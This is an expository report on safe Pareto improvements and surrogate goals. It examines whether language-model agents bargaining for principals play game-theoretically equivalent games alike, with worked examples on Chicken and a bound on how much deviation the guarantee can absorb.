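# Do language-model agents play equivalent games alike? The assumption behind safe Pareto improvements

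## Safe Pareto improvements and the assumption they rest on

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to a strategic interaction that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement when it leaves nobody worse off. The improvement is "safe" when the parties can be sure of it without predicting how the original interaction would have gone.

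SPIs are mostly of interest when people delegate decisions. For example, a government appoints a commission, a firm hires a negotiator, and some people and companies now let software built on language models act for them. The person or organization with the stake is the *principal*, and whoever or whatever picks the action is the *representative*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) worked out the theory for this setting. The usual recipe, as DiGiovanni describes it in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, is to make conflict less harmful but commit to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before. This depends on the representatives actually bargaining that way. If they bargain differently because conflict is less harmful, or merely because the new situation is presented differently, one of the principals may lose.

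### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's running example, a sparsely populated desert lies between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Neither wanted it until geologists found oil there. Each country decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise a military, which makes four actions: demand with military (DM), refrain with military (RM), demand with only the country's leader (DL), and refrain without a military (RL). Refraining with a military means yielding the desert but building defenses at home. Aliceland picks the row, Bobbesia picks the column, and each cell gives Aliceland's payoff first.

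| | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** (demand, armed) | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RM** (refrain, armed) | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DL** (demand, unarmed) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** (refrain, unarmed) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries make armed demands, they fight a devastating war and each gets −3. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the other country −5, so going without a military is a mistake whatever the neighbor does. Removing the unarmed actions leaves only the top left corner of the table, where each country wants to demand if the other will refrain, and to refrain if the other will demand. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. It has two pure Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side gains by switching alone. Each equilibrium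 favors a different country, and the payoffs give no reason to pick one over the other. If each country acts on the equilibrium it prefers, both demand and they go to war.

The parliaments do not make this choice themselves. They appoint commissions, led by Alice and Bob, and by default they tell them to do the best they can for their country. The SPI changes the instructions. Both commissions may now choose only between DL and RL, so nobody raises an army, and both must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were war. The commissions then face this game:

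| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Apart from the labels, this is the armed corner of the original. One should arguably expect the commissions to play it the same way, and in that case each outcome of the old game has a counterpart in the new one:

| Commissions would have played | Countries would have got | Commissions now play | Countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
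| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

The commissions score the unarmed clash at −3, because their instructions put that number there. The countries themselves get 1 each from it.

The pretended −3 matters. If the parliaments only banned armies and told the commissions the true payoffs, DL would beat RL whatever the other side did (1 against 0 if the other demands, 2 against 1 if it refrains). Both commissions would then demand, and each country would get 1. That is much better than war, but a country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert, for a payoff of 2, would be worse off, so its parliament would have a good reason to refuse. The pretended −3 keeps the stakes the same for the commissions, which preserves each country's chance of winning the desert and removes only the war.

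Each parliament also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise Bobbesia could send its army against a neighbor that has promised not to have one. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider instructions of the form "if the other side's instruction is analogous to this one, play the new game; otherwise play DM". They prove that such instructions can sustain any SPI as an equilibrium between the principals, provided default play guarantees each principal at least what it could secure against an opponent trying only to hurt it.

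### Why the principals cannot just agree on an outcome

This may seem needlessly indirect, since the parliaments could sign a treaty that fixes (RM, RM), which gives each country a payoff of 1, and do without the commissions.

Sometimes they could. In the armed corner's only symmetric equilibrium, each country demands with probability 1/4. War then breaks out one time in sixteen and each country gets 3/4 on average, so a sure 1 is better for both. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this equilibrium but set it aside, because their game is symmetric only for simplicity and in many games it is not clear which equilibrium the players should expect. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

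The parliaments delegate because they trust the commissions' judgment above their own, so they are badly placed to predict it. They may be unable to assign any probabilities to the outcomes, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. Players who do have beliefs about the outcomes may still fail to agree. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each player in Chicken might expect to get its own favorite equilibrium, and then no agreement looks good to both. Or the players might only claim to expect it, to improve their bargaining position. An SPI avoids these problems because nobody has to state, or even have, a forecast.

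In the journal version of their first paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume for simplicity that the representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own. This leaves open how representatives choose when they are trying to do what the principals told them.

### Definitions

A *normal-form game* consists of a set of actions for each player and, for each player i, a utility function uᵢ that assigns a payoff to every *outcome*, which is a combination of one action per player. An action *strictly dominates* another if it gives its player a higher payoff against every combination of the other players' actions. Removing a dominated action can make another action dominated, so one repeats the removal until no dominated actions remain. The result is the *reduced game*, which is the same whatever the order of removal. In the Demand Game, the reduced game is the armed corner.

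Two games Γ and Γ′ are *isomorphic* if one can match up their actions one to one, by a function Φᵢ for each player i, so that

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ₁(a₁), …, Φₙ(aₙ)) + cᵢ

for every player and every outcome, with each λᵢ greater than zero. In words, the games become identical after one renames the actions and changes the unit and the zero point of each player's payoff scale. Neither change affects which risks a player who maximizes expected utility should take. For the Demand Game the matching sends DM to DL and RM to RL, with λ = 1 and c = 0 for both countries.

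Rescaling has a larger effect in an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and the other outcomes give (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3). In the replacement, a crash gives each driver −2, and the other outcomes give (5, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 4). Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the games are isomorphic (λ = 2, c = −5), and every new outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces. But the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs shrinks from 14 to 7. An ideal player has no reason to care about that, but a real one, human or software, might well dare more often when a crash gives −2 instead of −9.

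An *outcome correspondence* is a claim about how the same representatives would play two different games. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome they would reach in Γ. The principals do not know Π, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes as a policy that maps games to outcomes. Let Φ assign to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of Γ′. The correspondence holds if Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty. When the set has one member, the claim specifies a single outcome of Γ′. For example, if the commissions would go to war in the old game, they clash unarmed in the new one. A larger set makes the claim vaguer, and an empty set amounts to a claim that the representatives never reach that outcome of Γ. A correspondence from Γ to Γ′ and another from Γ′ to Γ″ together give one from Γ to Γ″.

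With this in place the definition of an SPI is short. Call the game the representatives would otherwise play the default game, Γ, and the one they receive instead the transformed game, Γˢ. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal, with certainty.

The u on both sides is the principals' own utility, not the numbers they give the representatives. The SPI is strict if, in addition, some principal has a positive probability of doing better.

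Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ exactly when a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence holds between the two games. Such a correspondence pairs each default outcome only with outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good for every principal. If one holds, the actual outcome of Γˢ is always among those paired with the default outcome, so Γˢ is an SPI. Conversely, if Γˢ is an SPI, we can pair each default outcome with every outcome of Γˢ that is at least as good for every principal. By the definition of an SPI, the actual outcome of Γˢ is always among these, so this correspondence holds.

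Therefore, except in trivial cases such as a game with one outcome that everybody likes best, establishing an SPI requires a claim about Π, that is, about behavior, as well as the payoffs.

### The two assumptions and the derivation

Oesterheld and Conitzer get their claims about behavior from two general assumptions, which they consider weak.

Assumption 1 is that the representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action from the game does not change what they play. The second half requires more than the first. A commission might never choose DL but still find DM more attractive because DL is next to it on the list and looks worse. This would violate Assumption 1, under which a representative may not consider how many other actions an action dominates. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the assumption is no longer plausible when the representatives can make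 binding commitments of their own or meet repeatedly.

Assumption 1 is enough to establish some SPIs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. By Assumption 1, the representatives would both defect, so an instruction that leaves each of them only the option to cooperate is an SPI. The new game has only one possible outcome, so we need no further assumption about how they would play it.

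Assumption 2 is that the representatives play isomorphic games isomorphically when the games contain no strictly dominated actions. That is, if Γ and Γ′ are two such games, there is some isomorphism Φ between them with Π(Γ′) = Φ(Π(Γ)). The assumption requires this of only some isomorphism because a game can be isomorphic to itself in several ways. Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, is isomorphic to itself if one renames Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock. If the equation had to hold for that renaming too, a player who plays Rock would have to play Paper in the same game. It does not matter for Pareto improvement which isomorphism holds, since Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are. They also acknowledge an objection from focal points, cases in which people coordinate on whatever label stands out, and respond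 by assuming that no context outside the payoffs bears on the decision.

The derivation for the Demand Game takes two steps. First, four applications of Assumption 1 remove DL and RL for both countries and leave the armed corner, which the commissions play exactly as they would have played the full game. Second, Assumption 2 links the armed corner to the transformed game, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM. Together, these steps give the table of counterparts above. The countries' own payoffs are unchanged in three rows, and in the fourth, war, which gives each country −3, is replaced by an outcome that gives each 1. So the transformed game is an SPI, and a strict one if there was any chance of war.

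Without Assumption 2, the argument is incomplete. Suppose the commissions would have settled on (DM, RM) in the original game, with the desert going to Aliceland, but settle on (RL, DL) in the unarmed version, perhaps because Bob is bolder when no soldiers are involved. Nobody fights in either case and the total payoff is the same, but Aliceland's payoff drops from 2 to 0.

This dependence can be easy to miss in more recent work. In the 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld build the assumptions into the definition. They call a game an "isomorphism SPI" if its reduced form is isomorphic to the original game's reduced form and each outcome is Pareto-better than the corresponding original outcome. This simplifies the mathematics, and they are open about what they assume. But an SPI in this sense depends only on the two payoff tables, so one can verify it without knowing anything about who will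 play.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral when only one principal changes its representative's allowed actions or utilities. In their example, two robots share a resource, and each chooses which of two projects to work on. Robot 2 manages the resource and guards it closely because Robot 1 would otherwise steal, and this guarding leaves both worse off. If Robot 1's owner commits it not to steal, the guarding can stop. But this also changes the payoffs for the choice of project, and the other owner may fear that the robots will now settle on the project he likes less. To keep the choice of project from shifting, Robot 1's owner therefore also has to change her robot's utilities so that the new game is isomorphic to the old one.

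### Surrogate goals

Threats were the first application, and the SPI for them is a *surrogate goal*. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) built and tested agents with such goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless Bob retreats from the local market. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes her money and the ads harm Bob. So Bob gives his agent an added goal, which is to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on ads. Alice can now make the *surrogate threat*, to burn the money, instead of the *default threat*, to run the ads. It costs her the same and is as likely to work, but Bob is unharmed if she carries it out. As with the two commissions, the agent has to respond to the harmless version as it would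 have responded to the harmful one. Much of this work began at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. According to its page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea there in unpublished work in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar one. The term dates from Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, in which an agent adopts a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Baumann already wanted the agent to respond to threats in the same way as before the change. The general theory of SPIs came later.

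### What a language-model agent receives

The theory doesn't depend on what a representative is made of, but the plausibility of its assumptions does. A language-model agent is a program built around a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program draws a token according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text, and repeats. It divides the network's raw scores by a setting called the *temperature* before converting them to probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the draw less random and favors the likeliest token. A negotiating agent's input text, or *prompt*, might contain the principal's instructions, a description of the situation and the messages so far. Developers often let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called *chain of thought* and can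 change the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of asking which college the first-born child of George W. Bush's successor graduated from. Models that had to reply in one word commonly answered "Yale", which Bush attended, but ChatGPT-4 identified Malia Obama and answered "Harvard" when it had room to reason.

A language-model agent receives a text rather than a game as defined above. The text may include a payoff table, but more often it describes a market, an asset and somebody making demands. Two prompts that describe isomorphic games are different inputs. The network may recover the common structure from both, or the names of the actions, the size of the numbers and the tone of the story may directly change its probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that training a model to predict the next token does not by itself teach it to answer one prompt as it would answer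 another. They also suspect that merely explaining surrogate goals in the prompt could pull the model toward answers typical of game-theoretic texts.

Sampling also causes a problem, because the definitions require certainty. An agent that gives in to a threat in 30% of runs can give in on one run and refuse on the next, even when the prompt is identical. Unless the two runs share their random draws, we can at most require such an agent to give in with the same probability under every description of a game.

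## Theory: what kind of agent satisfies the assumption

Assumptions 1 and 2 would be useless if no agent could satisfy both, so Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one that does. Their agent has a book, an idea they borrow from the game theorist Ken Binmore, and its only skill is finding the right page.

### The book

Each page describes one game that has no strictly dominated actions. The actions have numbers instead of names, and a mark next to one of them shows what to play. No two games in the book are isomorphic, but every reduced game is isomorphic to some game in the book, so each reduced game has exactly one page. Unless we restrict which games can come up, the book needs infinitely many pages. All players' copies contain the same games, but the marks can differ between copies.

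Given a game, the agent does the following:

1. It removes strictly dominated actions until none remain.
2. It finds the page whose game is isomorphic to what is left.
3. It matches the actions of its game to the numbers on the page. If several isomorphisms would do, all the agents choose among them by the same fixed procedure.
4. It plays the action that matches the marked number.

In the Demand Game, Alice crosses out DL and RL for both countries and turns to the page for this version of Chicken, where DM matches action 1 and RM matches action 2. Action 1 is marked in her copy, so she plays DM. In the unarmed game she has nothing to cross out, so she turns straight to the same page, now with DL as action 1 and RL as action 2, and plays DL. If action 2 is marked in Bob's copy, he plays RM in the Demand Game and RL in the unarmed game, and Aliceland gets the desert in both.

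This agent satisfies Assumption 1 because deleting a dominated action in advance only does part of step 1, and the order of removal doesn't change which page the agent reaches. It satisfies Assumption 2 because isomorphic reduced games share a page. Translating from one game to the page and then to the other game is an isomorphism that maps the agents' play in the first game to their play in the second.

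Step 1 must be limited to strict dominance. One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. In some games, removing weakly dominated actions leaves a single outcome, but which outcome is left depends on the order of removal. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a version of Assumption 1 for weak dominance would be inconsistent in such games.

The agent would satisfy both assumptions even if a publisher placed the marks at random. The assumptions are about consistency, and being a good negotiator is neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy them.

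The book also offers a way around the problem that sampling causes. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that deterministic play is implausible in a game like Rock–Paper–Scissors, and suggest that the book's actions were chosen at random when it was printed. For repeated use, a page can hold a sequence of random actions, like the RAND Corporation's book of random numbers. Other people may know only that Alice demands with probability 1/4, but she still does in the unarmed game whatever she would have done in the armed one.

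Isomorphisms in this theory never swap the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that "Player i" must be the same person or company in both games. So an agent can satisfy the assumption if it plays boldly as Aliceland and timidly as Bobbesia, but not if it plays timidly as Aliceland just because the prompt lists Aliceland second.

Matching a game to an equivalent one is easy when each player has two actions, since there are only four ways to match the actions, but it gets harder in large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that checking whether a given promise to avoid certain actions is an SPI is about as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem in general.

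### Interchangeable actions

Some games, such as Rock–Paper–Scissors, are isomorphic to themselves in several ways. This is why Assumption 2 requires only one isomorphism and why step 3 needs a procedure for choosing it. The procedure must use something other than payoffs, such as alphabetical order, so even the book's reader depends on labels in these games.

This does not weaken the guarantee, because if one isomorphism is Pareto-improving, all of them are. Two isomorphisms between the same pair of games differ only by a relabeling of the original game onto itself. Such a relabeling may stretch and shift a player's payoffs, but it must map the set of payoffs onto itself, keeping the best payoff best and the worst worst. This is possible only if no payoff changes, so each outcome is mapped to one with the same payoffs. For example, rotating the actions in Rock Paper Scissors turns Rock against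 Scissors into Paper against Rock, and the same player wins.

Assumption 2 also has to be limited to reduced games. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors with an extra, strictly dominated action. In one version the action is "resign and give the opponent $10 if they play Rock", and in the other the opponent gets the $10 if they play Paper. The extra action breaks the symmetry, so the only isomorphism between the versions sends Rock to Paper. If Assumption 2 applied, a player who plays Rock in one version would have to play Paper in the other. But by Assumption 1 the extra action can't matter, and without it the two versions are the same game.

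A harder problem is that the agents need to share the procedure in step 3. Suppose two robots get 1 each if they pick the same lane and 0 if they don't, and a replacement game pays 2 for the same lane and 0.5 for different lanes. The games are isomorphic, and the replacement pays more whether or not the lanes match. Both robots' books mark action 1. In the old game, both robots number the left lane 1. In the new game, the lanes have other names, and one robot numbers the north lane 1 while the other numbers the south lane 1. They now pick different lanes and get 0.5 each instead of 1.

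The version of Assumption 2 in Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper allows for this, since it lets a different isomorphism map each player's action. Chicken has only one isomorphism, so the old and new versions are equivalent there. In the lane game, the new, weaker version rules nothing out, because any outcome of the replacement game could follow any outcome of the original.

Neither version connects a game to a copy in which an action appears twice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a Demand Game in which Aliceland also has an action DM′ with the same payoffs as DM against an armed neighbor. In that game, their two assumptions no longer yield a useful SPI. One would also have to assume that agents ignore duplicates, which isn't obvious for an agent that reads its options as a list.

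### Focal points

The book's reader ignores the names of the actions, but sensible players often have a reason to use them. This objection relies on focal points, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people win a prize if they write down the same one of two words without conferring. If the words are "heads" and "tails", both may well write "heads" because each expects the other to. If the words are strings of random letters, they have little basis for choosing the same one and will often fail to match. The two games are isomorphic, but people who play them differently do better than people who ignore the labels.

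This objection is serious because principals need SPIs most in games where the payoffs leave several reasonable outcomes open. Something other than the payoffs then has to determine the outcome, and labels are an obvious candidate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that players should plausibly play the new game like the old one, and expect the same of each other, because the change preserves the equilibria and the dominance relations. That is a good reason to think the same outcomes remain reasonable, but it doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Alice and Bob could switch from one equilibrium to the other when the armies are removed from the game, without either making a mistake in either game.

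Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context which affects the decision should count as additional information, on top of the actions and utilities. Then either Assumption 2 doesn't apply to games with such context, or one has to translate the context along with the actions. They don't work out how to translate it.

Sometimes the context needs no translation. If both commissions find it natural that Aliceland should have the desert because it lies on Aliceland's side of a river, that reason still applies without the armies. But if they expect Aliceland to make the demand because of its famous military tradition, the tradition has no counterpart in a game without soldiers. The parliaments could tell the commissions to act as if Aliceland were equally famous for sending its leader abroad, but the commissions would then have to pretend about the context as well as the payoffs. I expect this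 problem to be common, because an SPI works by removing the harmful part of a conflict, and that removes a lot of the context too.

The reply therefore saves Assumption 2 but narrows it to games whose context is irrelevant or can be translated from one game to the other. If we can attribute any difference in play to context after the fact, though, no behavior could count against the assumption. For a principal to rely on it, someone has to list in advance which features are context and how each translates. Any word of a language-model agent's prompt might belong on that list, and only experiments can show which words do.

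### Where a learned agent can depart from the book

Training may or may not produce a language-model agent that behaves as if it had a book, and it can go wrong at several points.

The agent may reconstruct the wrong game from the text. For example, if it overlooks an instruction to treat an unarmed clash like a war, it ends up with a game in which demanding is always better. Even an agent that perfectly follows a fixed rule for playing each game would then apply the rule to the wrong game. Asking the agent to write out the payoffs can reveal this error, although an agent that writes them out correctly may still not use them.

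An agent with the right payoffs can still let the labels or the story guide its choice. For instance, it might refrain more often when the prompt mentions soldiers. Attending to labels helps Schelling's players coordinate because they expect each other to do the same, but an agent gains no coordination from reacting to a word its counterpart ignores.

A model may also value the outcomes differently from what it was told. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that this doesn't happen, but a model may bring preferences from its training, such as a dislike of war stronger than −3 or a reluctance to burn money. In the unarmed game the other payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, so only a clash payoff of exactly −3 makes it isomorphic to the armed corner. If Alice privately scores the clash at −1, she is still playing a kind of Chicken, but it is no longer isomorphic to the armed corner and may be played differently.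 She can satisfy Assumption 2 with respect to her own values and still break the correspondence that the parliaments rely on.

Finally, the agent may play more boldly because it knows the new game is harmless. This is the most discussed objection to surrogate goals and SPIs, and it applies to the principals as well as their agents.

### Bolder because less is at stake

A representative may still play the same way when she knows that a clash is harmless. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments could pay the commissions according to the new payoff table. If an unarmed clash costs Alice as much money as a war would have, she has no selfish reason to take more risks just because her country is safe.

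But nobody pays the parliaments this way, and they choose whom to appoint. Suppose they can pick either hawks, who always demand, or doves, who always refrain. The countries then get these payoffs:

| Commissions | Without the SPI | With the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Hawk against dove | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Dove against dove | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without the SPI, a parliament that expects its neighbor to send a hawk should send a dove. With the SPI, a hawk is better whatever the neighbor sends (1 instead of 0 against a hawk, 2 instead of 1 against a dove). The pretended −3 removes the temptation for the commissions but not for the parliaments, so both parliaments appoint hawks and each country gets 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert is worse off, just as it would be if the parliaments had told the commissions the true payoffs.

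Assumption 2 holds in this example, since hawks demand in both games and doves refrain in both. The definition of an SPI compares two games played by the same representatives, but here the prospect of an SPI changes who the representatives are. Hawks will spread without anyone planning it if governments copy whichever neighbor did best, or if a developer keeps the version of an agent that earned the most while threats were harmless. Hawks that then meet someone who never agreed to the SPI will fight a real war.

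Surrogate goals have the same weakness. Since Bob loses nothing when Alice burns her $100, he is tempted to deploy an agent that refuses more often. If Alice expects this, the surrogate threat is worth less to her, and she may go back to threatening to run the ads.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and discusses two conditions that might prevent it. *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had declined the SPI. A reader of the book satisfies this condition if its instructions are to play the original game when the counterpart declines, since both games are on the same page. The instruction to play DM in that case, from Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, does not satisfy it. The hawks also satisfy participation independence, so the condition doesn't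 solve the parliaments' problem.

*Foreknowledge independence*, which is meant to address that problem, requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before settling on them, that its counterpart would not participate. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The Center leaves open whether SPIs need foreknowledge independence, but the condition does ensure that adopting an SPI won't make an agent more aggressive toward those who don't participate.

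One way to satisfy the assumption may be for the agent to adopt the surrogate goal before anyone decides how much to demand. Whoever sets the demands then has a stake in the threats that follow and no wish to inflate the demands, whereas someone setting them earlier would lack that stake. For the parliaments, this would mean handing the appointments to officials who already suffer from an unarmed clash as they would from a war. This seems workable for a principal that delegates once and does not intervene afterwards. It is much less convincing for a company that retrains its agent every few months and judges each version by the company's own profits.

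### Counterparts who cannot see the book

Alice's consistency alone does not protect Aliceland. If she follows her book but Bob plays more boldly without armies, (DM, RM) can become (DL, DL), and Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2. Each side therefore has to consider what the other knows and believes. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two difficulties of this kind.

Private information can prevent two games from being isomorphic for both players. Bob may think that burning $100 and running $100 worth of ads are equally attractive threats for Alice, when she knows of an agency that would run the same ads for $60. Because the ads are cheaper for her, she will keep threatening to run them. Baumann proposes making the surrogate goal a more attractive target, for example by having Bob's agent respond to a threat to burn $50 as it would to a threat of the full ad campaign.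 But Alice can then threaten Bob for less money. An arbitrarily small concession would be enough with perfect information, but with private information Bob has to accept a worse bargaining position to get a better chance of deflecting the threat.

The other difficulty is making the surrogate goal credible. People infer an agent's goals largely from its actions. If it keeps avoiding death, they conclude that it wants to survive. Ideally, though, an agent devotes no resources to its surrogate goal, because the principal doesn't care about it. A threatener who sees no effort to protect the surrogate goal will doubt that it is real and target the original goal instead. The agent could devote a few resources to the surrogate goal to convince threateners, but that is wasteful. Baumann prefers that developers make the agent's goals transparent to everyone.

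Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that verifying whether a representative really plays by altered utilities requires a detailed view of how it decides, which they consider infeasible when the people with a stake in the decision make it in their own minds. Similarly, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that existing results on when agents would agree to SPIs assume each side can verify what the other would have done in situations that never arose. The Center lists as an open question whether it would be enough to verify that an AI has received a surrogate goal and that its principal has fully delegated to it.

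## Theory: how much deviation the guarantee can absorb

An SPI must hold with certainty, and an agent that samples a new answer each time cannot guarantee that. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note that outcome correspondences cannot express randomized play. One could list every relevant mixture of actions as a separate action, but they find that cumbersome.

For language-model agents, we therefore need a weaker assumption, one about probabilities. We can then ask how far an agent may depart from it before a principal loses.

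### Matching probabilities

Suppose an isomorphism Φ links the reduced default game to the transformed game, and each outcome's counterpart is at least as good for every principal. As before, Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives reach in Γ. The distributional version of the assumption is

Pr[Π(Γˢ) = Φ(a)] = Pr[Π(Γ) = a] for every outcome a.

If the representatives would have clashed 3% of the time in the default game, they clash 3% of the time in the transformed game, and likewise for every other outcome. No principal is then worse off on average, because each outcome's replacement is as likely as the original and gives every principal at least as high a payoff. This holds for cautious principals too, because for any payoff, the chance of getting at least that much is no lower than in the default game.

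The principals still don't have to forecast anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a principal who has several models of how the representatives operate but doesn't know how likely each one is. She should prefer the transformed game if it is at least as good under every model and better under some. With matching probabilities, the same argument works for average payoffs. The models may differ in how often they predict the representatives will clash, but under each one her average payoff is at least as high in the transformed game.

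Even if agents choose each action equally often in both games, a principal has no guarantee of doing at least as well in every single case. Take the version of Chicken from Sauerberg and Oesterheld in which a clash gives each player −9, a lone darer gets 5 and the other player 1, and mutual swerving gives 3 each. In its mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6. Suppose the transformed game changes only the clash, which is now worth 0 to the principals, and the agents still dare with probability 1/6. If they use the same list of random numbers in both games, they make the same choices in both, and nobody ever does worse in the transformed game. If they draw new random numbers for each game, each player does worse in the transformed game than in the default game about 24% of the time.

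The two pairs produce identical statistics. Only one of the games ever takes place, so a principal whose agent swerved while the other agent dared cannot find out whether its agent would have won the default game.

Matching probabilities can at least be tested, unlike matching single outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues do this for threats by sampling an agent's answer 20 times per scenario, estimating the squared difference between its probabilities of giving in to the two kinds of threat, and averaging over scenarios. Sampling noise inflates the raw squared difference between observed frequencies. For example, if two prompts each made an agent give in with probability 0.5, the squared difference with 20 samples per prompt would average 0.025, which looks like a shift of 16 percentage points. The researchers correct for this noise, so their estimates are right on average, though individual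 estimates can be negative. They note that a true value of 0.001 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points.

That is an average over scenarios. With 101 scenarios, the size of their dataset, a value of 0.001 could also mean a shift of 32 points in one scenario and none in the other hundred. This is a problem if the threatener gets to choose the scenario.

### The bound

The usual measure of deviation is the *total variation distance*, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If an agent should give in 30% of the time but gives in 25%, d is 0.05. Here d compares how the representatives actually play the transformed game with how they would play it if the probabilities matched exactly.

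For each principal i, let Gᵢ be the average gain over the default game under exact matching, and let Rᵢ be the difference between the principal's best and worst payoffs in the transformed game. These are the principal's own payoffs, and not the numbers it gives its representative. In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from the principal's best outcome to its worst, which costs d · Rᵢ. Therefore

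actual average gain ≥ Gᵢ − d · Rᵢ,

and principal i still gains on average whenever d < Gᵢ / Rᵢ. This ratio is the principal's tolerance. It does not depend on the unit of the payoff scale, so dollars and cents give the same answer.

Meeting the condition is enough to be safe, but failing it doesn't mean the principal loses, since most deviations don't turn the best outcome into the worst.

To apply the condition, a principal has to know Gᵢ, which usually depends on how often the default game would have ended badly. SPIs were supposed to make that forecast unnecessary, and they do when play matches exactly. Once we allow for error, the principal needs at least a rough idea of what would have happened by default. The exception is a transformed game that raises the principal's payoff by some minimum amount in every outcome, because that amount is then a lower bound on Gᵢ.

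### A worked example

The following table compares the default game with two replacements. The first changes only the clash, as above, and the principals tell their agents to keep treating it as −9. The second is Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *token game*, in which the players make symbolic moves that they have committed to turn into real actions and payments. The payoffs in the default game and the token game come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, and the arithmetic from here on is this report's own.

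| Outcome | Probability | Default game | Only the clash changes | Token game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | 1/36 | −9, −9 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5/36 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 5/36 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 25/36 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Average for each player | | 2.67 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

If only the clash changes, each player gains 0.25 on average and has payoffs ranging from 0 to 5, so the tolerance is 0.25/5, or 5%. In the token game, each player gains 1.17 and the payoff range is 7, so the tolerance is about 17%.

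Now suppose that Player 1's agent becomes bolder because the clash is harmless, and dares with probability q. Player 2's agent still dares with probability 1/6. When only the clash changes, Player 2 gets these averages:

- If Player 1 dares: (1/6) · 0 + (5/6) · 1 = 0.83
- If Player 1 swerves: (1/6) · 5 + (5/6) · 3 = 3.33

Player 2's overall average is 3.33 − 2.5q, which drops below the default 2.67 once q exceeds about 27%. Player 1 averages 4.17 when its agent dares and 2.67 when its agent swerves, so Player 1's overall average rises with q.

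In the token game, Player 2 averages 2.17 if Player 1 dares and 4.17 if Player 1 swerves. Player 2 does worse than it would by default only if q exceeds 75%. Player 1 averages 3.83 whether its agent dares or swerves, so it gains nothing if its agent dares more often.

The agents might also become bolder together. Each then averages 3 − 3q² when only the clash changes, and 4 − 6q² in the token game.

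| | Only the clash changes | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance from the bound | 5% | 17% |
| Player 2 loses if only Player 1's agent gets bolder and dares more than | 27% | 75% |
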